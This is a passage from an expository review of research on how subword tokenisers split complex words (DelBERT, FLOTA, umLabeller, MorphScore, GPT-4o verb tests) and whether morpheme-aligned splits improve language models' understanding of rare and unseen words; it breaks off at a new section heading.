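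Such labels are called weak because they come from the texts around a word and may have little to do with its meaning. A word that occurs in only one review gets that review's rating, even if the word is neutral. When Hofmann and colleagues tested people on 100 random words from each set, accuracy ranged from 71 per cent for Amazon to 78 per cent for ArXiv. They treat these figures as an upper limit for the models.

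They fine-tuned each model 20 times with different random seeds, which determine the random elements of training. They also trained two reduced versions of DelBERT. The stem-only version received the real stem, with one fixed random vector replacing every prefix and another replacing every suffix. The affix-only version received the real affixes, with a single random vector replacing every stem. The scores below are average F1 scores on the test words. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases it finds.

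| Model | Amazon | ArXiv | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DelBERT | 0.639 | 0.723 | 0.701 |
| BERT with WordPiece | 0.624 | 0.700 | 0.664 |
| Stem only | 0.573 | 0.697 | 0.684 |
| Affixes only | 0.539 | 0.603 | 0.596 |

DelBERT gains 1.5 points on Amazon, 2.3 on ArXiv and 3.7 on Reddit. These gains are modest, but random variation in training can't explain them, because the standard deviation across the 20 runs was at most 0.3 points for either model. There was also limited room for improvement. On ArXiv, BERT scored about 8 points below humans, and DelBERT closed more than a quarter of that gap. On Amazon, it closed about a sixth. These fractions are rough, because human accuracy was measured on only 100 words and could easily be off by several points.

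Hofmann and colleagues tested the prediction that a better split helps most with rare words by dividing the words into groups with up to 5 occurrences, 6 to 500, and more than 500. DelBERT was more accurate than BERT in the first two groups on all three word sets. In the most frequent group, the two models did about equally well on ArXiv and Reddit, and BERT did slightly better on Amazon.

This is the study's best evidence for two routes, particularly the result for frequent Amazon words. If morphologically valid pieces were simply better input, they should help with frequent words too. They didn't, which fits the idea that BERT has stored these words under WordPiece's tokens and retrieves them less easily in another form. However, a single mapping trained more on the frequent sequences could produce the same pattern.

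DelBERT also reached its best score after fewer passes through the training words than BERT. Hofmann and colleagues explain that DelBERT can combine units that already have meanings, whereas BERT has to learn the patterns of derivation by changing its weights.

### Recovering the stem and combining it with affixes

DelBERT's advantage could come from having the stem intact or from being able to combine the stem with the affixes. The reduced versions help to separate these explanations. For topic, the stem is nearly enough. For example, a model can assign *antimicrosoft* to computer science from *microsoft* alone. The stem-only model almost equals BERT on ArXiv (0.697 against 0.700) and beats it on Reddit (0.684 against 0.664), although it can't distinguish between prefixes. Including the real affixes adds 2.6 points on ArXiv and 1.7 on Reddit.

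For sentiment, the stem-only model scores 5 points below BERT and 6.6 below DelBERT, and affixes alone do even worse. Both parts are needed because a prefix such as *un-* can reverse the sentiment of the stem. The Amazon words are therefore the better test of whether BERT computes a meaning from parts, but correct splitting helped least on them. Noisier labels may partly explain this, since many words don't indicate whether a reviewer was satisfied, while most content words give some hint of the topic.

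The results for individual affixes follow the same pattern. DelBERT's accuracy exceeded BERT's by 0.023 for the average prefix and 0.013 for the average suffix, a statistically significant difference. WordPiece breaks up the stem much more often in prefixed words, so there are more bad splits to correct. Prefixes also always add to the meaning of a word, whereas suffixes often mainly change its word class.

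On the two topic tasks, DelBERT gained most on the prefixes where WordPiece had the highest error rate. That error rate accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in gains between prefixes on ArXiv and 27 per cent on Reddit. It accounted for only 2 per cent on Amazon, where the largest gains were for prefixes that can change the sentiment of a word, such as *non-*, *anti-*, *mal-* and *pseudo-*. This suggests that DelBERT uses the combination of prefix and stem when the task depends on it.

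Hofmann and colleagues then looked at words that DelBERT consistently classified correctly and BERT consistently got wrong, and found three types of failure. The last two columns give the average probability each model assigned to the correct class.

| Type of failure | Word | WordPiece's tokens | BERT | DelBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A suffix changes the stem's spelling | *applausive* | *app*, *##laus*, *##ive* | 0.029 | 0.847 |
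| | *isotopize* | *iso*, *##top*, *##ize* | 0.039 | 0.985 |
| | *prematuration* | *prem*, *##at*, *##uration* | 0.089 | 0.848 |
| The stem has no word-internal token | *superannoying* | *super*, *##ann*, *##oy*, *##ing* | 0.278 | 0.967 |
| | *antimicrosoft* | *anti*, *##mic*, *##ros*, *##oft* | 0.013 | 0.936 |
| | *nonmultiplayer* | *non*, *##mu*, *##lt*, *##ip*, *##layer* | 0.216 | 0.950 |
| The prefix merges with part of the stem | *overseasoned* | *overseas*, *##oned* | 0.219 | 0.956 |
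| | *inkinetic* | *ink*, *##ine*, *##tic* | 0.035 | 0.983 |
| | *promosque* | *promo*, *##sque* | 0.066 | 0.961 |

When the tokeniser merges the prefix with part of the stem, the model loses the stem and also receives a misleading word. *Superbizarre*, which gave the study its title, begins with the token *superb*, and BERT tends to classify it as positive. The pieces of the stem in *antimicrosoft* are uninformative rather than misleading, but BERT does even worse on it than on *overseasoned*.

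These are the most extreme cases in sets of tens of thousands of words, and the average gain is only a few points. Hofmann and colleagues don't list the words that BERT classified correctly and DelBERT didn't. The examples show how a split can mislead the model, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### What else changed along with the boundaries

DelBERT places boundaries differently from WordPiece and also restores the spelling of stems, as in *isotope* + *ize*, so part of its gain on suffixed words could come from the restored letter.

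Prefixed words received a hyphen, which by itself had improved BERT's predictions in the DagoBERT experiment. *Anti-Microsoft* and *pro-mosque* are also normal spellings, and BERT's pretraining data may have included some of these hyphenated forms. A word that seems unseen without a hyphen may therefore be one that BERT has stored with a hyphen. Neither the hyphen nor the restored spelling can explain the whole result, because DelBERT did better on both suffixed words, which have no hyphen before the suffix, and prefixed words, whose stems normally keep their spelling.

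The random division into training and test words is harder to dismiss. It ensured that the test words were new to the classifier, but not that their stems were. The words in all three sets come from at most 20,259 stems, and even the Reddit set has more than 85,000 words. Many stems must therefore occur in several words, some of which will have ended up in training and others in the test.

Suppose that the training words include one that begins with *microsoft* and belongs to computer science. DelBERT can learn that the token *microsoft* indicates computer science and apply this to *antimicrosoft*, because it receives the same token again. BERT can't do this as easily, because WordPiece splits the stem into *##mic*, *##ros*, *##oft* after a prefix. DelBERT would perform better, but mainly because its tokens are consistent between training and test. It might have learned everything it needed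 about the stem during fine-tuning, without using a meaning from pretraining.

In the main DagoBERT task, choosing a prefix, Hofmann and colleagues compared a random division of the data with one in which training and test shared no stems. For words that occurred only once, the fine-tuned model did about equally well on both (0.373 and 0.375). For the most frequent group, its score fell from 0.957 to 0.417 when the test stems were new. The random division probably also put different sentences with the same derived word into both training and test, so shared stems probably don't explain the whole drop. The result for the rarest words is reassuring, but a stem is a much better guide to a word's topic than to which prefix it will take.

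The best answer to this objection is the test of possible words, where no stems were shared and the correct split still performed better, even with frozen weights. However, that task differs from predicting meaning. Repeating the DelBERT experiment with separate stems would show whether the correct split still improves predictions of meaning.

### Finding the longest piece first

Hofmann, Schütze and Pierrehumbert (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Method to Mitigate Undesirable Properties*, proposed FLOTA ("Few Longest Token Approximation"), a method that needs no list of affixes. WordPiece looks for the longest token at the beginning of a word, but FLOTA looks for the longest token anywhere in it. WordPiece splits *undesirable* into *und*, *es*, *ira*, *ble*. FLOTA processes the same word as follows.

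1. Search the word for the longest string in the vocabulary. This is *desirable*.
2. Replace those letters with placeholders, so that letters on either side of a gap can't join to form a false match. This leaves *un* and nine placeholders.
3. Search the remainder in the same way. The longest string is *un*.
4. Stop when no letters are left, or when the number of tokens reaches a limit set in advance. Put the tokens in their original order, which gives *un*, *desirable*.

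With a low limit, FLOTA leaves out part of the word. The idea is that a few meaningful pieces can be more useful than a full set of meaningless ones.

The longest piece is often, but not always, the stem. In *superbizarre*, *bizarre* has seven letters and *superb* has six, so FLOTA correctly picks *bizarre*. In *overseasoned*, *overseas* and *seasoned* both have eight letters. The published procedure searches from left to right, so it takes *overseas*, as WordPiece does.

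Such cases seem to be uncommon. Hofmann and colleagues compared FLOTA's splits with human ones for about 11,000 words per model. Each word consisted of a prefix and stem, a stem and suffix, or two stems, and both parts were in the model's vocabulary. FLOTA matched the human split for about nine words in ten, well above the rate for any of the three standard tokenisers.

They then fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet, a 2019 model that uses Unigram, to sort the titles of scientific papers into 20 subfields, separately for computer science, mathematics and physics. Each subject had a small dataset of 2,000 titles and a large one of 20,000. To make the task difficult, they favoured titles with many prefixed words. In the table, the first figure is for the model's own tokeniser and the second for FLOTA.

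| Model and tokeniser | Splits matching human ones | F1, small set | F1, large set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (WordPiece) | 0.664, 0.896 | 0.470, 0.485 | 0.659, 0.661 |
| GPT-2 (BPE) | 0.625, 0.861 | 0.324, 0.382 | 0.507, 0.542 |
| XLNet (Unigram) | 0.756, 0.922 | 0.454, 0.428 | 0.641, 0.646 |

GPT-2 benefited most, and its tokeniser, BPE, produced the splits that matched human ones least often. BERT's gain almost disappeared with more training data. XLNet did worse with FLOTA on the small set, though it had gained about a point on the development titles. The small test sets had only 400 titles per subject, so differences of a point or two mean little.

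FLOTA doesn't restore spelling or insert hyphens, so neither can explain the clear gain for GPT-2. This makes it somewhat more likely that boundaries also mattered for DelBERT. But the task was again to classify text by topic. When BERT received just one FLOTA token per word, it scored 43.6 per cent, less than 2 points below the best result with more tokens. With only the first WordPiece token of each word, it scored 38.2 per cent. One well-chosen piece of each word, usually the stem, is almost enough to classify a title, so the experiment provides little evidence about combining stems with affixes.

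FLOTA helped most when Hofmann and colleagues removed some of the spaces between words in the test titles. On the large set, BERT's score fell to 0.554 with WordPiece but only to 0.632 with FLOTA. FLOTA searches anywhere in a string, so it is good at finding whole words that have run together. It is less suitable for grammatical tasks, because a low limit on the number of tokens often removes suffixes. *ChapGTP, ILLC's Attempt at Raising a BabyLM* (2023), an entry in a competition for models trained on little text, lists FLOTA among the techniques that were "not entirely successful".

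### Larger models and arbitrary splits

All the models discussed so far are small by current standards. BERT has about 110 million weights, whereas the models in the following experiments have billions and can answer questions without being fine-tuned for the task.

Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting subword tokenization*, tested the hyphen on three such models. They asked each model whether words like *unintended* contain a negation, and gave two worked examples in the prompt. Writing *un-intended* instead raised accuracy on negated words from 0.890 to 0.916 for GPT-4, from 0.855 to 0.948 for Flan-T5 and from 0.767 to 0.956 for LLaMA-2. The hyphen also made the tokenisers isolate the negative affix far more often. LLaMA-2's tokeniser did so in 98 per cent of words, up from 66 per cent.

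The hyphen marks the affix as well as changing the tokens, so better tokens may not be the reason for the better answers. Truong and colleagues report hyphenated results only for words that contain a negation, so a model that answered "yes" to every word with a hyphen would have had a perfect score. On sentences from film reviews, the models did about as well or better when the text contained words with negative affixes, so any harm from bad splits was too small to notice there.

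A cleaner test changes only the tokens and leaves the text as it is. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Broken Tokens?* with three instruction-tuned models, which are models trained after pretraining to respond to requests. In one condition, they randomly split the tokens of each prompt into smaller pieces from the model's vocabulary. In the other, they split each prompt into single characters. None of the models had been trained on such input. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept, averaged over 20 benchmarks.

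| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Qwen lost less than a tenth of its performance when its input was split into single characters, which suggests that these models do not need meaningful tokens to understand a word. Models that scored higher with their normal tokenisation kept more of their performance, and finer splits generally reduced performance more than coarser ones.

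Zheng and colleagues found that Llama could recognise unusually split words even before instruction tuning. The pretrained version correctly repeated such words 90.8 per cent of the time, against 92.0 per cent for the instruction-tuned version. Neither version could reliably distinguish an unusually split word from a misspelt one. Tolerance of unusual splits had first seemed to come from instruction tuning, because models that had only been pretrained produced garbled text, such as "I aam glade tio hear", when they received single characters. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model treats the prompt as full of spelling mistakes and continues in the same style, while the tuned model has learned to answer fluently whatever the prompt looks like.

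Later work also found that the tolerance is real but incomplete. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed OLMo-2 through pretraining and measured how far a new split shifted its internal representation of a prompt. The shift became smaller in every layer except the last, but it never disappeared. On programming problems, the model's results with unusual and normal splits improved together, with a large jump at the start of instruction tuning.

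English is also a favourable case. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested models in 27 languages on six tasks. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8 per cent of its performance on average, about twice its loss in the English tests of Zheng and colleagues, although the benchmarks were different. Qwen3-8B lost 11.4 per cent and Gemma-3-12B 9.9 per cent. Losses tended to be larger in languages whose text the tokeniser already broke into many pieces.

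These losses may occur because finer splits make the prompt longer. To test this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one task with random splits that had almost the same number of tokens as the normal ones. Most of the loss remained, so the position of the boundaries matters in itself.

### Why familiar words don't settle the case of unseen ones

Large models can evidently retrieve most stored meanings from many splits, including very bad ones. This weakens one part of the argument based on BERT, where DelBERT's slight disadvantage on frequent Amazon words suggested that a new split can stop a model from retrieving a stored meaning.

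They don't show that a large model can interpret an unseen word that has been split badly. The benchmarks consist of material such as exam questions, general knowledge and arithmetic problems, written mostly in familiar words. Derived words that are missing from the pretraining text will be so rare in them that a model could misunderstand every one and still have nearly the same average score. *Preserving Morphemes* found this kind of masking in Nepali, where the only lasting benefit of morpheme-aligned tokens on practical tasks was in recognising unseen names.

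A benchmark question also gives context that the DelBERT task didn't, so a model may be able to answer from the rest of the question and the answer choices even if one word is unclear. Even the word-repetition test of Zheng and colleagues doesn't require a model to know what a word means, since the model can put *templatize* back together letter by letter.

The way large models tolerate unusual splits is another reason for caution. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that models given single characters internally rebuild the tokens they would normally have received, and that removing these rebuilt tokens lowers performance. Rebuilding helps with a familiar word because the tokens lead to its stored meaning, but if an unseen word normally has a bad split, rebuilding restores that split. If a model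 receives *templatize* as single letters and recovers *te*, *mp*, *lat* and *ize*, changing the input has not helped.

Zheng and colleagues also found that moving the boundaries within numbers greatly improved Llama's arithmetic. Llama normally splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so that 1000000 becomes *100*, *000*, *0*. Grouping from the right gives *1*, *000*, *000*, in which the groups correspond to millions, thousands and units. On addition and subtraction with ten-digit numbers, this change raised Llama's accuracy from 36.5 to 70.2 per cent without any training. Most such sums resemble unseen derived words in that the model can't have stored the answer and has to compute it from the parts. It does so much better when the parts are meaningful.

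For derived words, much depends on whether a large model can recover a familiar stem inside an unfamiliar word. BERT couldn't recover *annoying* from *super*, *##ann*, *##oy*, *##ing*, but a model that can process *annoying* one letter at a time might. *Overseasoned* should be harder, because the model would have to disregard the stored meaning of *overseas* to recover *seasoned*. The tolerance experiments can't show whether large models do either, because none analysed unseen words separately.

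## Comparing words that existing tokenisers split well and badly

Every tokeniser splits some complex words at morpheme boundaries and others in the wrong place. Researchers can therefore group words by how they are split and compare the model's accuracy on each group, without changing the model or its tokeniser. Because the model receives its usual tokens, an unfamiliar split can't stop it from retrieving a stored meaning. The design also suits commercial models such as GPT-4o, which outsiders can't retrain. However, the groups contain different words, so one group may be easier for reasons unrelated to the splits.

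### Morphological and "alien" splits

Batsuren, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Subword Tokenization*, sorted English words with the program umLabeller. The program uses UniMorph, a database that breaks words into their morphemes. It labels a single-token word "vocabulary" and gives no label to a word missing from UniMorph. It labels every other split either "morphological" or "alien". The program would process a two-token split of *motivated* as follows.

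1. Look up the morphemes. UniMorph derives *motivated* from *motivate* and *-ed*, and *motivate* from *motive* and *-ate*.
2. List the valid ways to divide the word into two pieces. These are *motivate* + *ed* and *motive* + *ated*.
3. Compare the tokens with each valid division, position by position, and keep the highest number of matches.
4. Label the split morphological if at most one token fails to match, and alien if two or more fail.

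If a tokeniser produced *motiv* + *ated*, the second token would match and the split would count as morphological, despite the missing *e*. *Mot* + *ivated* would match nothing and count as alien. The rule allows one mismatch because stems often change spelling. Wrong boundaries rarely pass, since moving a boundary changes the pieces on both sides of it. Two linguists from the team checked 300 labels and judged 98 per cent of them correct.

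The same word can fall into different classes under different tokenisers, as these examples from Batsuren and colleagues show.

| Word | GPT tokeniser | Label | ALBERT tokeniser | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *jogging* | *j*, *ogging* | alien | *jogging* | vocabulary |
| *clerking* | *cler*, *king* | alien | *clerk*, *ing* | morphological |
| *stepstones* | *step*, *stones* | morphological | *steps*, *tones* | alien |
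| *swappiness* | *sw*, *appiness* | alien | *swap*, *pi*, *ness* | morphological |

Batsuren and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT and three related models, ALBERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on three tasks called the Out-of-Vocabulary Generalization Challenge. In the definition task, the model predicts whether a definition fits a word. The false pairs are deliberately close. For example, one test item pairs *mouther* with "a wind from the south", the definition of *souther*. In the morphology task, each item names inflection, derivation or compounding, and the model predicts whether the word contains it. In the word-pair task, the model predicts whether two words are related in meaning, as *visitor* and *traveler* are. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the first two tasks.

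| Model | Definition: vocabulary | Definition: morphological | Definition: alien | Morphology: vocabulary | Morphology: morphological | Morphology: alien |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 93.3 | 71.4 | 67.2 | 86.1 | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| BERT | 95.3 | 77.0 | 72.4 | 88.5 | 86.2 | 82.3 |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 72.4 | 66.8 | 91.5 | 85.6 | 78.4 |
| DeBERTa | 95.9 | 75.5 | 68.4 | 91.8 | 87.5 | 84.8 |

All four models did better on morphological splits than on alien ones, by an average of 5.4 points for definitions and 4.2 points for morphology. The gap for definitions is small compared with the lead of whole-vocabulary words, which averaged 95.0 per cent, 21 points above morphological splits and 26 above alien ones.

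The word-pair task gave a different order. Accuracy averaged 89.6 per cent when both words had morphological splits, 77.7 per cent when both had alien splits, and 75.4 per cent when both were single tokens. The groups were small, with RoBERTa's tokeniser producing only about 43 pairs with two morphological splits. Even so, single tokens should not come last if only the number and position of cuts mattered. Pairs of common words may be harder to judge, because common words have many senses and the dictionary database behind the task counts pairs such as *bleed* and *medicine* as related.

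"Out-of-vocabulary" here means absent from the task's training data. Depending on the model, between 27 and 45 per cent of the words in the definition test were single tokens. The rest also came from a dictionary, so many of them must have appeared in pretraining. The results therefore mix stored and unseen words, with no separate figure for words whose meaning a model has to compute.

### Frequency, token count and transparency

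Tokenisers reserve whole tokens mainly for frequent words, so a model has usually seen an unsplit word far more often in training than a split one. *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel, 2024) tested whether the similarity between BERT's vectors for two words matched the words' similarity in WordNet, a database of word meanings. Among nouns with a single sense, words in unsplit pairs had a typical frequency of about 5,600 per billion words of text, compared with about 35 for words in pairs where BERT's tokeniser split both.

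To control for this, they made a smaller set from a narrow range of frequencies, though the unsplit nouns were still about four times as frequent as the split ones. They found that BERT and similar models often represented split words less well than unsplit ones, but among nouns with several senses, the split words did better. This fits the reversal in the word-pair task, where common words with many senses may have been at a disadvantage.

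Language models seem to give a word more probability when it has its own token. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) tested this using the fact that BPE and WordPiece add tokens one at a time until the vocabulary reaches its limit. The last few strings added and the first few left out should be alike in frequency and most other respects, so a sudden difference between them is probably due to tokenisation. Lesci and colleagues found that models with fewer than 100 million weights gave a string up to 17 times more probability if it had its own token. At 850 million weights, the factor was about 2.7.

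Frequency alone is therefore unlikely to explain the advantage of words that are in the vocabulary whole. However, the result concerns how readily a model predicts a string, not how well it understands the string. It also compares words kept as one token with words split into several, so it doesn't show whether a good split is better than a bad one.

Comparing words with morphological and alien splits is difficult because the two groups tend to contain different kinds of words. *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor, 2025) found that tokenisers were slightly more likely to respect the morphemes of frequent words, with a rank correlation of 0.12. This difference in frequency would favour the morphological group even if the position of the splits had no effect.

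umLabeller's definition of an alien split depends partly on the number of tokens. If a word has more tokens than morphemes, the tokeniser must have cut at least one morpheme into meaningless pieces, so the split is alien. The alien group therefore includes the most fragmented words. Fragmentation may matter less than it seems, since Garí Soler and colleagues found that extra tokens did not necessarily make a split word's vector worse.

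Transparency is a more serious problem for the definition task. Only words with several morphemes can have a morphological split, and the parts of such words often hint at their meaning. A model can match *clerking* with "the activity of recording business transactions" from *clerk* alone. Any split of *ovum* ("the female reproductive cell") is alien by definition, and the pieces give no such hint.

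Batsuren and colleagues report accuracy by class without adjusting for frequency, length, token count or transparency. Their gap of about 5 points is consistent with the theory that meaningful tokens help a model compute meanings, but these other differences could explain some or all of it. Researchers could avoid differences between words by comparing the same word under two tokenisers, as *clerking* would allow. But the models would also differ in their training, unless researchers pretrained models that were identical except for the tokeniser.

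### Valid boundaries and consistent splits in GPT-4o

An invalid split might do little harm if a word's stem always breaks into the same pieces. Di Marco and Fraser (2024), in *Subword Segmentation in LLMs*, tested this idea by examining boundaries and consistency separately. GPT-4o's tokeniser is consistent with the German verb *dramatisieren*, whose forms they show all beginning with *dram* + *atis*. It is inconsistent with Italian *vincere* ("to win"):

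| Form | Tokens |
|---|---|
| *vincere* | *v*, *inc*, *ere* |
| *vinto* | *v*, *into* |
| *vinci* | *vin*, *ci* |
| *vincono* | *vin*, *cono* |

Di Marco and Fraser gave GPT-4o an inflected verb, such as French *commandait*, and asked for its dictionary form, *commander*. They compared verbs split between stem and ending (*command* + *ait*) with verbs where a token straddled that boundary (*comm* + *anda* + *ient*). The test covered ten languages, with up to 500 verb forms in each group. To control for frequency, they made separate comparisons for forms that occurred up to 10 times, 11 to 500 times, and more than 500 times in Wikipedia.

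A clean boundary made no clear difference except in Italian. For the rarest Italian forms, GPT-4o gave 490 correct answers out of 500 with a clean boundary and 455 without one. For the rarest English forms, it did slightly better without a clean boundary, with 485 correct answers compared with 469. GPT-4o answered well over 90 per cent of the questions correctly in most languages, which left little room for an effect to appear.

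Consistency mattered more. Di Marco and Fraser measured it by comparing the sets of tokens, A and B, of two forms of a verb:

overlap(A, B) = number of shared tokens / number of tokens in the smaller set

Italian *sorprendere* ("to surprise") becomes *s*, *or*, *pr*, *endere*. *Sorprenderebbe* contains the same four tokens plus *bbe*, so the overlap is 4/4, or 1. *Sorprendiamo* becomes *s*, *or*, *pr*, *end*, *iamo* and shares three, for an overlap of 0.75. *Sorprese* becomes *s*, *or*, *pre*, *se* and shares two, for 0.5. The measure ignores morpheme boundaries, so even a division into *s*, *or* and *pr* counts as full overlap if it recurs.

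They chose 200 verbs with high overlap and 200 with low overlap for each of nine languages, leaving out English because its verbs have few forms. They asked GPT-4o not only for dictionary forms but also to produce an inflected form from a dictionary form and a grammatical description. The table gives average accuracy across the nine languages for prompts with no worked example.

| Task | Frequency in Wikipedia | High overlap | Low overlap |
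|---|---|---|---|
| Find the dictionary form | more than 500 | 97.3% | 89.8% |
| Find the dictionary form | 10 or fewer | 96.9% | 84.4% |
| Produce the inflected form | more than 500 | 96.9% | 92.2% |
| Produce the inflected form | 10 or fewer | 92.6% | 77.1% |

The gap is larger for rare forms in both tasks. When GPT-4o produced rare forms, the difference was statistically significant in all nine languages. This pattern resembles DelBERT's advantage, which was limited to less frequent words. It also fits the prediction that how a word is split matters most when a model has little stored knowledge of it. The worst result was for rare Hungarian verbs, where the number of correct dictionary forms fell from 158 with high overlap to 72 with low overlap.

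However, irregular verbs tend to have low overlap because their stems change, as in *vincere* and *vinto*. They would be harder than regular verbs under any tokeniser. Di Marco and Fraser removed the ten most common irregular verbs in each language, but they acknowledge that other stem changes remain and lower the scores. High overlap also makes the task easier because the prompt already contains the tokens for much of the answer.

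Di Marco and Fraser also split the verbs whose inflected and dictionary forms had few tokens in common into two groups, according to whether the two forms shared their first token. In most languages, performance was nearly normal when they did. For rare Finnish verbs, accuracy was 98 per cent with high overlap, 92 per cent with low overlap but the same first token, and 76 per cent with low overlap and a different first token. Hungarian was again an exception, with low scores in both low-overlap groups. Di Marco and Fraser suggest that the first token may carry most of the relevant meaning.

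Even when a word is not split, its token can lead a model to the wrong meaning. When asked for the dictionary form of German *lost* ("casts lots"), GPT-4o answered *verlieren* ("to lose") instead of *losen*. The word is a single token, which also represents the English word *lost*.

These experiments suggest that splitting words consistently matters more than splitting them at valid morpheme boundaries. However, they concern inflection, and a model can often find a verb's dictionary form by changing the ending, without knowing what the verb means. Even the rarest forms occurred at least once in Wikipedia, so none of them were unseen.

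### Negative affixes

Negative affixes such as *un-* and *-less* test meaning more directly, because a model that misses the affix gets the meaning backwards. Besides their experiment using hyphens to make affixes easier to isolate, Truong and colleagues examined words as tokenisers normally split them. They called a split correct if the negative affix was a token of its own. For *anticlinal*, *anti* + *clin* + *al* is correct even though the stem is split. *Antic* + *l* + *inal* is incorrect because the affix is part of a longer token, and *ant* + *ic* + *l* + *inal* is incorrect because the affix is split across two tokens.

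They applied this test to 2,089 words with a negative affix, then fine-tuned five models to recognise negation. The table shows how often each tokeniser isolated the affix and how often the model recognised negation in the test words.

| Model | Affix isolated | Negation recognised |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 51.6% | 94.0% |
| GPT-2 | 61.4% | 92.8% |
| RoBERTa | 61.4% | 93.1% |
| XLNet | 70.7% | 95.0% |
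| ALBERT | 73.7% | 93.3% |

BERT's tokeniser isolated the affix least often, yet BERT had the second-highest accuracy. Among larger models, which received instructions instead of fine-tuning, accuracy didn't rise with the quality of the splits either. GPT-4's tokeniser isolated fewer affixes than Flan-T5's, but GPT-4 recognised more negated words. Truong and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between whether a word was split correctly and whether the model answered correctly.

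GPT-4's errors help explain why. Of the 235 errors it made when given instructions and examples, 21 per cent involved words that reverse an action, such as *detach*, and 20 per cent involved words that reverse a direction, such as *downstairs*. People might also hesitate to call these words negated. About a tenth of the errors came from mistakes in the word list, such as the inclusion of *uncle*. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in deciding what counts as negation, which a better split wouldn't help with.

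Models can also ignore an apparent affix. Truong and colleagues collected 330 words that have no negative meaning but whose first or last token, as split by Flan-T5's tokeniser, looks like a negative affix. Flan-T5 correctly classified 95.8 per cent of them as not negative. Most of its mistakes were on words such as *unidirectional*, where the tokeniser had split *un* off from the prefix *uni-*.

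The results show that a model doesn't need an isolated affix to recognise negation in familiar words. They provide less evidence about how well a model computes meanings, because a model that has stored the meaning of *unintended* can answer without analysing the word. Truong and colleagues didn't match the well-split and badly split words for frequency, length or number of tokens, so other differences between the words could have hidden a weak effect of splitting. Such differences could also have exaggerated the effect that Batsuren and colleagues found.

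### From words to languages

If valid splits help a model, it might do better in languages where its tokeniser more often splits words at morpheme boundaries. Testing this requires a score for each language. Catherine Arnett and Benjamin Bergen introduced one called MorphScore, initially for 22 languages. It measured how often a tokeniser split words at the boundary between the stem and any suffixes after it.

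Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, criticise this measure for ignoring all other cuts. Splitting *gathered* into single letters gets a perfect score because one of the cuts falls before *-ed*. So does splitting Turkish *arabaları* into *araba* + *ları*, although *ları* contains two suffixes. Tokenisers are usually worse at finding the boundaries that this score leaves out. In English words with at least three morphemes, the tokeniser that Poelman and colleagues tested found 86 per cent of the boundaries between stem and suffix but only 45 per cent of the others.

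Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor later extended MorphScore to 70 languages and added a penalty for unnecessary cuts. They compared each word with its dictionary form, so *launched* and *launch* give the stem *launch* and the suffix *-ed*. They then calculated two scores:

precision = correct boundaries / all boundaries the tokeniser placed

recall = correct boundaries / all boundaries in the reference split

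The reference split of *books* is *book* + *s*. A tokeniser that produces *boo* + *k* + *s* places two boundaries, one of them correct, so its precision is 1/2. It finds the only boundary in the reference split, so its recall is 1.

The new version still treats everything after the stem as one suffix, so a tokeniser that correctly split *arabaları* into *araba* + *lar* + *ı* would lose precision for the boundary between *lar* and *ı*. The method also works only when the stem keeps its form, which excludes irregular words and most words in Arabic and Hebrew. Because it starts from dictionary forms, it mainly covers inflection, so its results have limited bearing on derived words.

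Arnett and colleagues compared these scores with the published results of five models, some in several sizes, on seven tasks. The tasks included topic classification, reasoning and subject–verb agreement. They controlled for model size and the share of each model's training data in each language, since both affect performance. For some models, they had to rely on estimates of that share.

Alignment and performance had a small negative correlation. Alignment measured by recall explained 2.4 per cent of the variation in task scores, and alignment measured by precision explained 0.5 per cent, although a plot in the same paper shows 6 per cent for both. With the controls included, only recall improved the prediction.

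These results do not show that respecting morphemes harms a model. Recall rises when a tokeniser cuts words into many small pieces, because some of the cuts will fall on morpheme boundaries by chance. Llama 2 had the highest average recall of the five, 0.56, but a precision of only 0.13, and Arnett and colleagues attribute this to excessive splitting. Tokenisers tend to split words most heavily in languages that are scarce in their training data, where models also perform worst. If the controls did not fully remove this connection, high recall could accompany poor performance without causing it.

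Languages also differ in grammar, script and the quality of their benchmarks, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of splits. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems in a larger analysis, *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, by comparing models within the same language. They tested 29 measures of tokeniser quality, including MorphScore, on 159 models in nine languages. The models came from three collections designed to study the effects of tokenisers.

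The choice of tokeniser affected performance, but no measure predicted it consistently. The strongest overall correlation, with the number of tokens that begin with a space, was only 0.27. Almost every measure had at least a moderate positive correlation with performance on one task and a moderate negative correlation on another. Combining two measures barely improved the predictions. A correlation for or against morphological alignment in one language or model family is therefore weak evidence about others.

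The algorithm that built the vocabulary may also distort these correlations. *TokEval* (2026) examined 14 measures and suggests that some mainly distinguish one training algorithm from another, and that the algorithm itself strongly affects performance. One measure's correlation with performance on a test of English grammar narrowly lost statistical significance when a single Unigram tokeniser was removed. The same problem could affect morphological alignment, because Unigram tends to split words at morpheme boundaries more often than BPE does. If models with Unigram tokenisers perform better or worse for some other reason, alignment will appear to be the cause.

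## Tests with invented and newly coined words

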